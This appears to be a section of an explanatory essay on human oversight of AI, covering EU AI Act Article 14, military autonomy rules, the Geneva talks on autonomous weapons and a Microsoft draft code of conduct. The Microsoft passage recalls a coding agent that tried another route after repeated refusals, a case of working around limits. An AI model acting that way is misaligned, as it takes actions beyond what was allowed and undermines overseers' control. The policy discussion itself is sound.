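Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that those people must catch. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mostly by their use. High-risk uses include emergency patient triage, hiring and border control. An agent that answers complaints from a shop's customers would usually not be classified as high-risk.

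### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the triage assistant, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the hospital.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system and its interface to be designed so that people can oversee it while it is in use, so control exercised only before the system starts is probably not enough. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A tired clinician who confirms every ranking without reading it is arguably an example of such misuse. Under paragraph 3, the safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds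 them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

Paragraph 4 lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The table pairs each with a feedback channel that could support it in the emergency department. The Act does not prescribe these channels.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | A channel that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | A short document and practice cases beforehand, then alerts about unusual rankings during the shift |
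| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Regular feedback on how many wrong rankings the clinician accepted |
| 4(c) | Interpret its output correctly | The reasons and the uncertainty, shown beside each ranking |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A control that changes a ranking at once and tells the other staff |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | A stop button that also alerts the staff and hands them the queue |

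Clause 4(b) is the weakest of the five, because people can know about automation bias and still show it, as the AI-trained doctors did. A hospital might satisfy the clause with a training slide, which would help much less than telling clinicians about their own mistakes.

The word "reverse" in clause 4(d) applies when an output has already taken effect. If the assistant has sent a patient to the waiting room, the clinician has to be able to call the patient back before the delay does harm. The clause sets no time limit, so anyone challenging a slow override would have to rely on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1.

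None of the five clauses requires the AI to ask before acting. Paragraph 5 comes closest. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as face-recognition cameras, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The second check adds little if both people look at the same blurred picture and match score.

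Paragraph 4 applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves much to interpretation. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, advises companies on the whole article in its *Human oversight guideline*.

### Competent people, and a record of what happened

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not list time, but a clinician who gets ten seconds per patient would be hard to describe as supported. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. This creates a feedback channel from the hospital to the software company, which is the only party that can correct the model for every hospital.

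Under Article 12, high-risk systems must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match. The Act has no equivalent rule for a triage assistant, so a hospital could keep a complete log of the rankings and still have no record of what the clinician saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the organisation could show six months later which model version produced the recommendation, what confidence score appeared, and what else the clinician knew. An investigator would need these details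 to tell a careful decision from a careless one, and they are easy to store at the time.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in stages from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports. It left the wording of Article 14 alone and postponed its application. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates:

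- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage and hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. These sections contain Article 14 and the logging and deployer duties.

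### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. The best-known national rule for such systems is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

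The directive uses the term "judgment" rather than "control". A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the target type, area and duration, so a weapon that nobody can recall may still comply. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and even between functions of the same weapon.

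The directive also sets more concrete requirements, most of which an engineer could test, unlike the word "appropriate". A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

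NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One, "governability", calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Another covers explainability and traceability. The principles are political commitments and include no enforcement procedure.

### What the Geneva text says about control

On 4 September 2026, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed by consensus on elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the text covers any combination of weapons and technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Because the text defines these weapons by what they can do, it seems to include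 a weapon that could fire without approval, even if an operator approves every shot.

The passage on human control changed repeatedly. An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the last week of talks, paragraph 36 of the draft spelled out what that involved. Human Rights Watch's statement to the *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) listed four parts:

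- oversight by a responsible chain of command;
- limits on such things as target type, area, time and number of attacks;
- assurance that only a human can change the target or the mission parameters;
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the system.

The ICRC (2026) also wanted to keep these details because they offered practical guidance on how people exercise judgement and control. The final report left out several of them. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), compares that report with the June draft.

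| Subject | June 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Changes to targets or mission | No material change unless a human makes or approves it | Removed |
| Number of attacks | A limit among the possible restrictions | Removed |
| Understanding the system | States can predict, rely on, trace and explain its operation | Removed |
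| Effects of an attack | No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | Removed |

Some weaker wording on mission parameters may remain, since Turkey still referred to them in paragraph 36 a few hours before the adoption.

In the new word order, "human" clearly applies only to "judgement". Portugal, Pakistan and others objected that a machine could then exercise the control without human involvement. Pakistan had earlier distinguished the two terms, as Hankyoreh 21 describes. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to carry out that decision by starting, stopping or changing the attack. On this reading, judgement depends on the information that reaches the person and control depends on the instructions the person can send back, so a text that secures only human judgement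 leaves the second channel unprotected.

The states that wanted deletions gave reasons for them. Israel held that the law of war requires commanders to reasonably assess expected harm from the information available before an attack, not to foresee every effect of a weapon. The United States considered the clause on effects redundant because another clause already required lawful use. Russia, India and Israel thought that terms such as "explainability" were unclear. A delegate from the University of Nottingham replied with working definitions, for example that traceability means recording a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour and being able to reconstruct them. That definition seems clear enough to write into a contract, so vagueness was not a strong reason to delete the term.

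The group's Dutch chair cut another paragraph on making and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared "should" would weaken existing duties.

Governments also disagree about what the surviving phrase means. Turkey said in another United Nations transcript that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure lawful use but wants each state to choose its form, according to the transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In the same meeting, Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes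 at the last minute. If every state may define control for itself, the promise of human control rules out very little, which was Article 36's complaint about the British position in 2013.

On 21 November, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control".

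### Microsoft's draft code

Laws and treaties govern people and organisations, but a developer's policy can also set out how a model should behave when human control conflicts with success at a task. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

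This would settle the case of the coding agent that tried another route after several refusals. Under the draft, the agent should report that it cannot finish within the limits. The user gets less completed work but learns that the limits and the task conflict, and can then change one of them.

Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of the company's intentions but not of how its current models behave. Even after training, a ranking of priorities would be closer to OpenClaw's "soft guidance" than to an enforced limit. Testers could check whether an agent follows the ranking by giving it tasks that it can complete only by breaking a rule, then counting how often it stops. The stop button and the account permissions would still need to work when the agent does not follow the ranking.

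### Who takes the blame?

The main criticism of oversight rules is that they can make someone responsible for a system without giving them the time, information or authority to affect it. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". In Elish's cases, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

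In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent power to open the valve, and it went out when the power stopped. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Many people blamed the accident on operator error, although the panel had misled them. The Uber operator was in a similar position because the car gave its warning far too late, but that case is less clear because the operator had looked away from the road.

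*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. The policies can also do harm, because an agency may use ineffective human oversight to justify adopting a flawed algorithm, and then blame the person responsible for the oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this argument to Article 14 and finds "no evidence that it actually works". That is too strong as a claim about oversight in general, since the reasons RoboLeader gave did help people reject its wrong proposals. But the benefit depended on the details of the display, and a general duty of oversight does not specify which displays are effective.

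Article 14 of the EU AI Act places human oversight duties on the provider, and Article 26 places them on the deployer. Neither article makes the clinician who oversees the system liable for missing an error. But laws on negligence, employment and crime determine who pays or loses a job after a patient dies, and a hospital could point to the clinician's name on the approval. The duties on providers and deployers help that clinician only if a court or an employer takes them into account.

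The law could also require evidence that the oversight works. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and that the public then have a say before the agency adopts it. For the triage assistant, some of the evidence is simple arithmetic. If 40 patients arrive in an hour and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them all takes

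$$40 \times 3 = 120 \text{ minutes}$$

of work per hour, or two clinicians who do nothing else. A hospital that assigns one clinician for half of each hour has provided a quarter of the time needed, and no amount of training will make up the difference. It could add staff, or have the clinician check only the riskiest rankings and answer for that choice itself. Tests with planted errors would then show whether the checks catch anything.

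Such a requirement has drawbacks. A small hospital may be unable to run good tests, and a provider could design them to be easy, so an independent body would have to set or inspect them. Green's default is not to use an algorithm without evidence that people can oversee it. This could also do harm where staff working alone make more mistakes than the AI. The fairer comparison is between the options open to the hospital, including automated checks and people working without AI.

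The overseer should still bear some responsibility, because the tracing condition requires someone who understands the system and can answer for its use. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability is a reasonable way to divide it. If the records show that the clinician had nine seconds and the screen showed no reasons, the hospital and the software company should answer for the missed error. The clinician should answer for it if they had three minutes, the patient's notes and a working override, but confirmed the ranking without reading it.
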